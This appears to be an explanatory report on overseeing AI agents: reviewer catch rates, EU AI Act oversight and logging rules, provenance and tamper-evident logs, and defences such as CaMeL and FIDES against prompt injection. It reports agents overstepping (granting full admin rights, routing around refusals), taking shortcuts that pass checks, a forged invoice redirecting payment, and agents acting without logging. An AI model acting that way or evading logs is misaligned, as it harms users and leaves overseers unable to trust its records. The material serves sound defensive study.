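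Distrust of AI-written changes doesn't seem to affect how reviewers check them. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, but they described largely the same checks for both. All this research counts comments or collects opinions, so, like the coverage figures, it shows where people put their effort but not how many defects they found.

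### What oversight involves in a biology laboratory

Some errors are visible only to people with the right expertise. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had to use recordings of fruit flies in front of a small light to compare their walking speed with the light on and off. It had to average each fly's speed and then average across the group.

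The agent's final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so the task counted as a success. The team had to examine how the agent had worked to discover that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average. With a different fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer, and the output file would not have shown why.

Reading the whole record isn't practical even for small jobs. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

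Ryo (a pseudonym), the team's lead researcher, relied on quicker tests based on knowledge of flies. For a task about leg movements, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has already gone wrong. Glancing at the plot can replace a great deal of reading, but it can miss some errors. For example, Python counts from zero and the programming language MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

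The researchers also disagreed about how much to tell the agent in advance. Detailed instructions prevented some mistakes, but they took effort to write and, in one small trial, used more tokens. Sparse instructions let the agent choose its own method, which made its wrong assumptions easier to see.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they understand what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Companies often provide only a stop button. The fieldwork shows what a specialist can contribute that a hurried approver can't. It can't show how common these errors are, because it covers one team, whose job is to find agents' mistakes on tasks with known answers.

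### Choosing which decisions people keep

Human review is most useful where a mistake would have serious consequences and the reviewer has information that an automated check lacks. An organisation can start by sorting agents' actions by how easily someone can undo them and how far their effects extend.

| | Stays in the agent's own workspace | Reaches shared systems, money or other people |
|---|---|---|
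| **Easy to undo** | Let it run: overwriting a scratch file | Check automatically, review some later: moving a meeting |
| **Hard to undo** | Save a copy, then let it run: discarding unsaved edits | Hold for a named person: deleting live customer records, paying a new supplier |

Anthropic's severity scale combines how hard an action is to undo with how far its effects reach. A reversible change inside the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Considering the two factors separately helps when designing controls, because a backup makes an action easier to undo, while tighter access limits its reach.

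Whether an action goes to a human reviewer should depend on its effect, since the same command can be harmless or disastrous. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak. The effect isn't always clear from the command alone, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere in the session. When an action is held for approval, the prompt should therefore state what will change, who will be affected and whether anyone can reverse it. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing reversibility in permission prompts.

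Suppose this leaves the imaginary organisation holding 100 of its 3,000 daily actions for review. Each of its five reviewers would see 20 requests a day instead of 180, and would have 18 minutes for each instead of two, enough to trace where a supplier's bank details came from.

Reviewers should approve whole plans instead of single steps where they can. A plan states both the goal and the method, so an expert can object to a bad method before the agent uses it. For example, a biologist could reject a plan to use one fly to represent the group. But a good plan doesn't guarantee good execution. The team's agent had received an appropriate goal and then departed from the expected method on its own. An agent may also read something partway through that changes what it does. Approval should cover only the actions, data and destinations that the plan names, and anything else should be blocked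 or sent back to a person.

Limiting an agent's access removes some decisions entirely. An agent that can't reach the payroll system can't change it, even if a tired reviewer would have approved the change. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught it, but the check would have been unnecessary if the agent had lacked the power to grant such roles. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer users only a choice between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely control, so an organisation may have to set these limits in its own systems.

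Limits work only if they decide some actions without asking the user again. Yan had a third group of participants write a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked less overreach than the people who had no rules. All the private-data actions in the experiment were overreach, so "never" would have stopped every one without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They couldn't know that in advance, but an organisation can review its own past sessions to see which kinds of action were always overreach.

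A refusal needs to be just as clear. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and took another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with what he had meant. Refusing one attempt to open a password file leaves an agent free to look for a password elsewhere, which the instruction "Do not use any password for this task" would rule out.

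### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The organisation still won't know what its reviewers catch. It can find out with the method from Anthropic's experiment, by occasionally replacing the text of a request with a dangerous one, making sure that nothing can run, and recording the reviewer's answer. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. The organisation should also record how often reviewers refuse requests that turn out to be harmless, a figure missing from Anthropic's study.

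The test needn't be large. If the imaginary organisation plants ten cases a week among about 500 held actions, it will have 100 results after ten weeks. If reviewers stop 60 of them, the 95% interval will run from roughly 50% to 69%, which is precise enough to distinguish careful review from approving requests without reading them. The cases should resemble the errors the organisation worries about, and some should come late in the day. Planting them makes bad requests more common than usual, and research has found that people miss targets more often when they are rare, so the measured rate will probably be slightly too high.

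If the result is poor, telling reviewers to concentrate probably won't fix it. Sending them fewer requests or showing them better evidence is more likely to work. If neither does, the decision shouldn't depend on those reviewers, and the organisation can tighten access, rely on an automated check or keep agents away from that kind of action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, but its own experiment is a reason to measure how good their review is.

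### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants but would usually not include general coding agents. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which fits well with ranking decisions by their consequences.

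Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, but the article sets no minimum catch rate. Awareness may not help much, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. For an agent, the context includes how many requests a reviewer gets in an hour, which the organisation deploying the agent largely controls.

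The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to if both reviewers are tired or have read the same misleading summary.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. The initial date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending law, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. For systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes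 significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

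## Recording where an agent's information came from

A reviewer who doubts one sentence in an agent's report, or one payment the agent has made, needs only the few pages, files or messages that the sentence or payment was based on. A transcript contains them, but it lists everything in the order it happened, and a web page may appear a hundred steps before the action it affected. A provenance record links each piece of information to its source and to what the agent did with it.

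### What the record has to hold

For each piece of outside text, the record needs enough detail for a reviewer to find the text again, confirm that it hasn't changed and see what followed from it.

| Field | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Source address | Judge who is behind the text |
| Time of retrieval | Tell which version of a changing page the agent received |
| Content hash | Confirm that nobody has altered the saved copy |
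| Tool call that fetched it | See whether the agent searched for it, followed a link or opened a file |
| Step that used it | Find the point where it could have affected the work |
| Resulting claim or action | Start from the thing they doubt and work backwards |

A content hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing a single character gives a different code, so a matching hash shows that a saved copy is the text the agent received. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, so the organisation has to keep the copy too. The copy should contain the text sent to the model, which can differ from what a browser displays.

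*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that stores eight kinds of fact about each action: the tool call the model proposed, the rules that evaluated it, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources and earlier results behind it, the software versions in use and, for delegated work, which agent asked for it. The prototype omits the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and partly because some providers may forbid logging it.

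Writing such records takes very little time or storage. The prototype took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, mostly on synthetic workloads, and *AuditWeave* (2026) reports about 44,600 events a second on one processor core for a similar tool. If each of the imaginary organisation's 1,000 daily sessions produced 100 events (both numbers are assumptions), the records would take up about 51 megabytes a day, and copies of all the text the agents read would add a little over a gigabyte.

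Assuming 50 words per record, 100,000 records a day come to 5 million words, nearly 12 times what the organisation's five reviewers can read. Logs therefore make the volume problem worse unless reviewers can query them. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' invented incidents, a text search for checks by safety rules returned 79 events, only one of them relevant. A search on the structured field returned only the relevant event.

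### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV, a general model for provenance records. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) uses everyday examples to introduce the model's three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as a web page, a dataset or a chart. An activity, such as fetching a page, uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity. Both an AI agent and the engineer who started it fit this definition.

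Links between the items point backwards in time, from an entity to the activity that generated it, and from an activity to the entities it used. In Gil and Miles's example, a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She can follow the record from the chart to the step that drew it, then to a step that combined government data by region, and then to the original dataset and the list of regions, which gives her a short list of places where the mistake could be. The record also names the man who carried out both steps and the company he works for.

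A PROV record is only somebody's account of what happened. According to the documentation for prov, a software library that implements the model, two people can make conflicting statements about the same thing, and both statements can be valid PROV.

### Tracing one wrong figure

In an invented example, a research agent reads 60 web pages of 1,500 words each and writes a report containing 40 factual claims about city buses. One claim is that 78% of a city's buses are electric, which seems too high to a reviewer who knows the city. A text search for the figure finds nothing, because it doesn't appear on any of the 60 pages.

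The agent's program has stored a provenance graph. These are the links behind the sentence:

| Later item | Link | Earlier item |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence: "78% of buses are electric" | came from | Step 71: writing the report |
| Step 71 | used | Result: 78% |
| Result: 78% | came from | Step 64: dividing 312 by 400 |
| Step 64 | used | "312 electric buses", page 12 |
| Step 64 | used | "a fleet of 400", page 37 |
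| Saved copy of page 37 | came from | Step 41: fetching a news article |

The sentence, the result and the pages are entities, and the numbered steps are activities. The reviewer starts from the sentence, follows the links to the division and opens the two passages. Page 12 contains the bus operator's current count of electric buses. Page 37 is a news article from 2016, when the city had 400 buses of all kinds. The city now has 520, so the correct share is 60%. The agent's arithmetic was correct, and the article was accurate when it was published.

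| What the reviewer reads | Words | Time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 pages | 90,000 | 6.3 hours |
| The six links and the two passages | About 500 | 2 minutes |

A reviewer who read the pages in order and spotted the problem on page 37 would still need almost four hours. Checking all 40 claims through the graph, at 500 words each, would take 84 minutes. The imaginary organisation's five reviewers, who are assumed to have 30 hours a day between them, could check every claim in about 21 reports like this one each day, compared with fewer than five if they read every page.

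These times cover only reading, and judging whether a passage supports a claim can take longer. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes an experiment to measure how much time such records actually save. Reviewers would assess agent-written papers with and without the records, and researchers would compare how quickly they found unsupported claims and how much they agreed on what had gone wrong.

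The graph can also leave out a conflict between sources. If page 52 gave the current total of 520 and the agent ignored it, the graph has no link to that page, because the sentence didn't rest on it. Someone, or another model, would have to compare the pages to record the conflict. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes judging research agents partly by whether they disclose conflicts between sources. Its other measures are the share of claims that reviewers can trace, whether the sources support them, and whether checking takes less time than redoing the work.

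### Which links a program can log

In the bus example, the link between the number 400 and page 37 is much harder to record than the others. The program can log that it fetched page 37 and that the model requested a division. But all 60 pages were in the prompt when it did so, and an ordinary log doesn't show which page the number came from.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on this problem. Structured logs, the simplest design, list events in order. Execution graphs add links between steps and the things they depended on. Claim-support graphs connect each claim with the evidence for or against it. The survey defines nine kinds of link in all, and its most useful distinction is between the ways of establishing them:

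| Link | How to establish it | In the bus example |
|---|---|---|
| A step used or produced something | The program logs it | Step 41 produced the copy of page 37 |
| A passage supports a claim | A person or a model reads both and judges | The 2016 article doesn't support a claim about today |
| A source influenced a step | Someone reruns the step without it | Without page 37, the agent might have divided by 520 |

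Agents can also state links themselves, usually as citations. The survey treats these as the weakest kind of link because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

For the bus report, the easiest approach is to require the agent to name a passage for every number it uses, and to have a program confirm that the saved copy contains it. This proves that 400 appears on page 37, but not that the model got the number there, since it could have come from another page or from training. To find out, the organisation could rerun the step 60 times, leaving out a different page each time, with more reruns if the answers vary. This test can miss the source if two pages give the old total, because removing either one may not change the answer.

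This difficulty matters when an investigator wants to know why an agent did something. A reviewer correcting the report can usually ignore it, because a wrong claim with an outdated source needs fixing whichever page the model relied on.

More detailed logging won't solve the problem either, because a log of every token would contain neither kind of link. The survey by Wang and colleagues recommends logging each step and spending any remaining budget on the ability to rerun steps and on people who judge whether evidence supports a claim.

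Information is harder to trace once it has passed through a summary. If the program had compacted the conversation after page 40, the model would have taken the figure from a summary of 40 pages, and the log could only have been used to trace it to all of them. Subagents create a similar problem unless the main record links to their transcripts, and so does long-term memory, the notes that some agents keep between sessions. All the memory systems in the survey support storing and retrieving notes, but none fully supports handling conflicts between notes or checking them against evidence. If an agent saved "fleet of 400" as a note without its source, a later report could repeat the error with no record of where it came from.

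### Checking an action against its sources

Software can also follow these links before an action runs. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces ProvenanceGuard, a checker that looks for the basis of each proposed action in the user's request, the tools' documentation and the results of earlier tool calls. It works in three stages and stops at the first failure.

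- **Tool:** Does the tool suit the task? If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money does not.
- **Values:** Does each value have a source? A payment of $1,700 does if the user owes two months' rent at $850. A payment of $300 doesn't if the user wrote $30.
- **Interpretation:** Is there only one reasonable reading? "Handle it" might mean paying a request or declining it, so the checker stops the action. At this stage it doesn't see the agent's proposal, which could otherwise bias the answer.

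She and her colleagues compared this with asking a model directly whether an action matched the user's intent. They ran both methods with 11 models on two sets of recorded sessions.

| Sessions | What the rate measures | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, 148 bad | Misses | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, 34 good | False alarms | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench, 62 bad | Misses | 32.4% | 18.7% |
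| WorkBench, 326 successful | Sessions flagged | 31.2% | 13.0% |

Some of the successful sessions in the last row began with a vague request that the agent happened to interpret correctly, so that row isn't a strict false-alarm rate. The near-perfect result in the first row comes from cases chosen for their incomplete instructions, which the interpretation stage is designed to catch. With only 34 successful sessions, the small rise in false alarms could be real or due to chance.

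Much of the improvement came from simply asking about sources. A single prompt that covered the same three points cut misses to 14.7% and 20.9%, but it flagged 36.8% of the successful sessions, so the separate stages mainly helped by reducing interruptions on WorkBench and misses on Agent-SafetyBench. The strongest models had less room to improve. GPT-5 missed 2.3% of the bad WorkBench sessions when asked directly and 7.4% with ProvenanceGuard, though the difference may be due to chance.

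ProvenanceGuard averaged 3.6 model queries and $0.011 per case, compared with $0.003 for the direct question. It took 2.9 seconds per case with one small hosted model and 7.5 seconds with a model running locally. But the sessions averaged only about two steps, and the checker read about 4,000 tokens for each. Late in one of the imaginary organisation's sessions, assumed to be 300,000 tokens long, including the full history in every query would use around a million tokens per action. A practical version would have to select the relevant history first.

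The method has gaps at any length. It doesn't check text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email. It compares each action with the agent's own plan, which may be wrong. It also accepts any earlier tool result as a source, so a bank account number from a forged invoice would pass. Blocking actions because their source is untrusted is a separate technique.

### Signatures that arrive with the content

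All these records begin when the agent fetches something, but some content already comes with a record of its origin. Content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed statement to a file, usually an image, a video or a sound recording. The statement can name the camera or program that made the file and list later edits. It includes a hash, so software can detect any change made after signing.

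Software packages can carry something similar. The service that builds a package from source code signs a statement linking the package's hash to an exact version of the code. An agent upgrading a payment library could check this statement before installing the new package. A valid statement would show that the package came from the project's own code rather than, for example, from someone with a stolen upload password.

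Very little web content has a content credential or a build statement. Ordinary web text has no content credentials, many sites strip them from the images that people upload, and build statements apply only to software, where they are often optional. Probably none of the 60 pages about buses would have a signature from its author. A secure web connection does confirm which site sent a page, so the address in the record is usually reliable. For nearly everything else, an organisation depends on its own records.

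A missing signature is therefore weak grounds for suspicion, and a valid one doesn't make the content true. A signed photograph can appear above a false caption. A signed package contains whatever was in the source code, including any malicious code. The 2016 article would have been just as out of date with a signature. An organisation's own records have the same limitation. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* notes that a trace can faithfully record a biased benchmark.

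### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent with access to its own log may be able to change it, and so may the people who run the agent. The usual protection is a hash chain, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) implements in a simple form. Each entry's hash is computed from that entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and a program that recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

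A hash chain has two weak points. An edit to the final entry breaks no link, because nothing follows it. In tests at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a chain alone exposed edits and deletions at all but the final entry. Someone who controls the whole log can also rewrite it and compute a new, consistent chain. The defence is to regularly give a recent hash to someone else, so that a rewritten log won't match it. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain for this, at a projected $2.30 per 100,000 events, but they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

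Websites' security certificates already depend on public logs of this kind. Checking such a log can take very little data. *Right to History* (2026) cites work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

None of this reveals an event that the agent never logged. In an invented example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a channel that wasn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

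Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this point. An agent's log could be identical for a month in which it sent only the logged emails, all with approval, and a month in which it also sent an unapproved email without logging it. Someone who reads only that log can't tell the two months apart, so they can never justify concluding that a person approved every email. A single email from the agent with no matching approval is enough to disprove that claim, provided the approval log is complete and the agent doesn't control it.

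The same paper cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on logs that an agent's software keeps about itself. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

For consequential actions, a system that the agent doesn't control should write a second record. A mail gateway can do this for emails, and a payment system for payments. For web reading, the organisation can route all requests through its own server, which logs every page. The log could show that the agent fetched exactly 60 pages about buses, but not which of them affected the report. It would also miss anything that reached the agent another way.

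Complete records create a privacy risk because they hold whatever the agent saw, including passwords and customers' details. According to the survey, deleting sensitive material can remove what an auditor would need to verify. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype eases this conflict by encrypting the content of each event with its own key and chaining only the hashes. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys and still confirm that the contents are genuine.

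### What the law requires and what agents record

The EU AI Act will require logs for the same high-risk systems that need human oversight, from the same postponed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs' purposes include identifying situations where a system may present a risk and monitoring the system once it is on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.

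As Zhao and colleagues point out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. A log of tool calls that omits what they returned might satisfy the law and still leave a reviewer unable to trace a wrong figure. Technical standards may add some detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

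Current research systems fall well short of a full provenance record. Wang and colleagues surveyed observability and provenance systems and found no description of tamper-evident records for any of them. None of the 25 benchmark entries they catalogued tests the whole chain from evidence to final action. The survey doesn't measure what commercial products record, but the gaps in Claude Code's subagent logs and Codex's reasoning records suggest that commercial products fall short too.

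An organisation buying an agent can ask about its records before signing a contract. Zhao and colleagues suggest buyers ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. If a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which records the agent doesn't write.

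## Tracking what untrusted input can influence

Taint tracking can stop an agent from paying into a bank account whose number came from a stranger's email. A program marks data from untrusted sources, marks everything derived from it, and holds any consequential action that marked data could have influenced. A provenance record can show where the account number came from, but it won't stop the payment. Programmers used taint tracking long before language models. TaintDroid, for example, tracked private data through apps on Android phones.

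### Labels and how they combine

Researchers call the marks labels. An agent's output usually draws on several inputs, so a program that attaches labels also needs a way to combine them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, follow a practice that goes back to *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. A lattice is a set of labels ordered from less to more restrictive. Any two labels in it have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Whatever an agent derives from two inputs gets the join of their labels:

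$$\text{label(result)} = \text{label(input 1)} \sqcup \text{label(input 2)}$$

An integrity label records whether someone untrusted could have written the data. A confidentiality label records who may read it, either as a level or as a list of names.

| Kind of label | Input 1 | Input 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Trusted: the company's supplier list | Untrusted: an incoming email | Untrusted |
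| Confidentiality, by level | Public: a press release | Secret: draft accounts | Secret |
| Confidentiality, by name | Ana, Ben and Chloe may read it | Ben, Chloe and Dev may read it | Ben and Chloe may read it |

Before each consequential action, the program checks the labels against a set of rules. Costa and colleagues use two basic ones. The integrity rule allows an action only if the decision to take it and the details it uses are trusted. The confidentiality rule allows information to go only to people who are permitted to read it. This limits the damage if a stranger's text does steer the agent, because the agent still can't send customer records to an outside address.

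The label depends on where a text came from, not on how suspicious it looks, so an attacker can't remove the label by rewording the text.

### An invoice with a new account number

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay a printing company's March invoice. In the manager's own supplier list, the printer's account ends in 3318. The invoice email lists £1,840 due and includes a notice that the printer has changed banks, with a new account ending in 7702. Someone has broken into the printer's mailbox and added that notice.

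| Step | What joins the conversation | Its label | Conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pay the printer's March invoice" | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | Supplier list: account ending 3318 | Trusted | Trusted |
| 3 | Email: £1,840, new account ending 7702 | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4 | Model's request: pay £1,840 to 7702 | Untrusted | Untrusted |

The model wrote its payment request with the email in its context, so the request takes the email's untrusted label. Payments need a trusted label, so the program holds the request. The manager sees that the account number in the request came from an email and differs from the one in the supplier list. The manager then finds out which number is correct by calling the printer on a phone number the manager already had.

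The ProvenanceGuard checker would have let this payment through. But the label alone shows only that a text could have influenced an action, not that it did or that anything is wrong. If the model had ignored the email's claim and chosen the account ending in 3318, the program would have held that payment too, because the conversation was already untrusted.

### What the overseer no longer has to read

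People only need to review consequential actions that marked data could influence. The manager didn't have to read the email thread, and nobody has to approve a session that reads fifty web pages but takes no consequential action.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much approval work this saves. They counted the approvals agents needed for the tasks they completed in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. The figures are for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

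| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels the whole conversation | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planning model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, a version of FIDES that plans around the rules | About 17 | 59.1% |

All four agents completed similar shares of tasks when approvals were unlimited, so the savings didn't come from giving up on difficult tasks.

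If the imaginary organisation's agents asked for approval before each of an assumed 3,000 consequential actions a day, FIDES would cut the requests to about 1,170 at this rate. Reviewing those at two minutes each would still take 39 hours, and the reviewers have 30. Labels therefore work best combined with a short list of actions worth holding. If the organisation held only 100 hard-to-undo actions a day, perhaps 40 would carry an untrusted label, or eight per reviewer. The real share could be higher, since payments depend on outside documents more than most actions do.

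An action that isn't marked as influenced by untrusted input can still be a mistake. For example, an agent using only trusted data could misread the supplier list and pay the wrong company. Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, so an organisation would still want a person to approve its largest payments.

### CaMeL writes the plan before anyone opens the email

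The invoice agent was vulnerable because the model that read the email also decided what to do next. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates these jobs. A planning model, which sees the user's request but no untrusted text, writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, it passes the document to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

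For the invoice, the program might look like this (simplified and invented):

```
supplier = find_supplier("the printer")
email    = find_email(supplier, "March invoice")
amount   = extract(email, "total due")
pay(account = supplier.account, amount = amount)
```

The last line existed before the program opened the email, so the claim about a new bank can't change the account. The email can affect only the amount, which reaches the payment call labeled as untrusted. A rule could allow untrusted amounts up to a limit and send larger ones to a person for review. If the manager had asked the agent to pay "the account in the email", the account would also be labeled as untrusted, and the rule could stop the payment.

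CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program and that no marked value reaches a tool without passing the rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the values are correct. CaMeL also depends heavily on the rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the rule checks switched off, 138 of 141 injections in one test category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

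Three groups developing rival systems have rerun CaMeL, and their results differ a good deal.

| Rerun | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026), on AgentDojo | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 31% | 0.7% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, on AgentDojo with three models | 35% to 60% | 0.3% to 36%, for the worst type of attack |

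The 36% figure is hard to reconcile with CaMeL's guarantee. Loose or missing rules would explain it, given the results with the checks off, but the rerun may have differed in other ways. Researchers with competing systems also have little reason to tune CaMeL for the best task success. Kolluri and colleagues, whose own system is similar, put the loss in task success from designs like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

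AgentDojo's scoring can also overstate how often attacks succeed. In one travel task, hotel reviews contain a planted recommendation for a different hotel. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that booked the right hotel and then quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

CaMeL is slow as well, because it calls the model repeatedly and has to generate code. Sequeira and Iqbal measured it at 26.6 seconds per session, compared with about 4.3 for their own system. It also performs poorly when nobody can write the program in advance. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL scored 0% with two of the three models tested and under 4% with the third.

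### FIDES hides untrusted text inside the agent loop

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time. It labels every message, tool result and argument. When a result's label marks it as less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

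In the invoice example, the model would receive the supplier list but not the body of the email. It could have an isolated model extract the amount, store the result as another variable, and request a payment to the account ending in 3318. It would make that decision in a trusted conversation, even though the amount came from outside. FIDES can apply different rules to different arguments, so the company could require a trusted account number but accept an amount marked as untrusted.

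The model can also read a variable's contents, which CaMeL's planner can't do. The whole conversation then takes on the variable's label. If that label is untrusted, the rules block any later action that requires a trusted one.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The columns for the four settings show the percentage of harmless tasks completed, and the last column shows how many times planted instructions actually succeeded.

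| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| One label for the conversation, rules on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES, rules on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

Hiding text recovered only eight of the roughly 42 percentage points lost to the rules. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names and sometimes opening text it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES beat the single-label agent by 16 points, and its score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Newer models would presumably do better. FIDES also needs extra model calls to query its hidden variables, and Costa and colleagues had not optimised it for speed or token use.

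The zeros partly reflect two choices the researchers made. They excluded a few cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks, such as actions that the rules deliberately allowed, and they marked a type of data as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The test therefore shows that the rules hold when the labels are right, but gives little evidence of how often a company would label its data correctly. The rules matter here too, because 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES with enforcement switched off.

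For secrets, FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means it controls data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what someone could infer from the agent's choices. If an agent emails a lawyer only when the results it reads are bad, anyone who sees the email being sent can guess that the results were bad. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out such inferences, but it would mean banning nearly all public actions after the agent had read anything secret. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive.

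### When the agent has to read the text

Hiding untrusted text can work very well when the next step doesn't depend on it. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on browser tasks such as upvoting a post, where strangers had planted instructions in the surrounding posts. No attacks succeeded, and Prudentia needed no approvals, while an agent that asked before every consequential action needed one to four per task.

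Other tasks are impossible without reading. For example, an agent can't "book a meeting if someone has asked for one" until something has read the emails. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way, including more than 40% of those in banking and Slack.

FIDES partly solves this by having an isolated model read the emails and answer only yes or no, which leaves a stranger almost no room to pass on an instruction. A rule can let that answer decide whether the agent books a meeting. A planted email could then at worst trigger an unwanted meeting, although the time and guests would still come from the emails. Letting the model choose from a short list of permitted tasks works the same way. A to-do list that could contain anything can't be restricted like this, so the agent has to read it, and everything it does afterwards is marked as untrusted.

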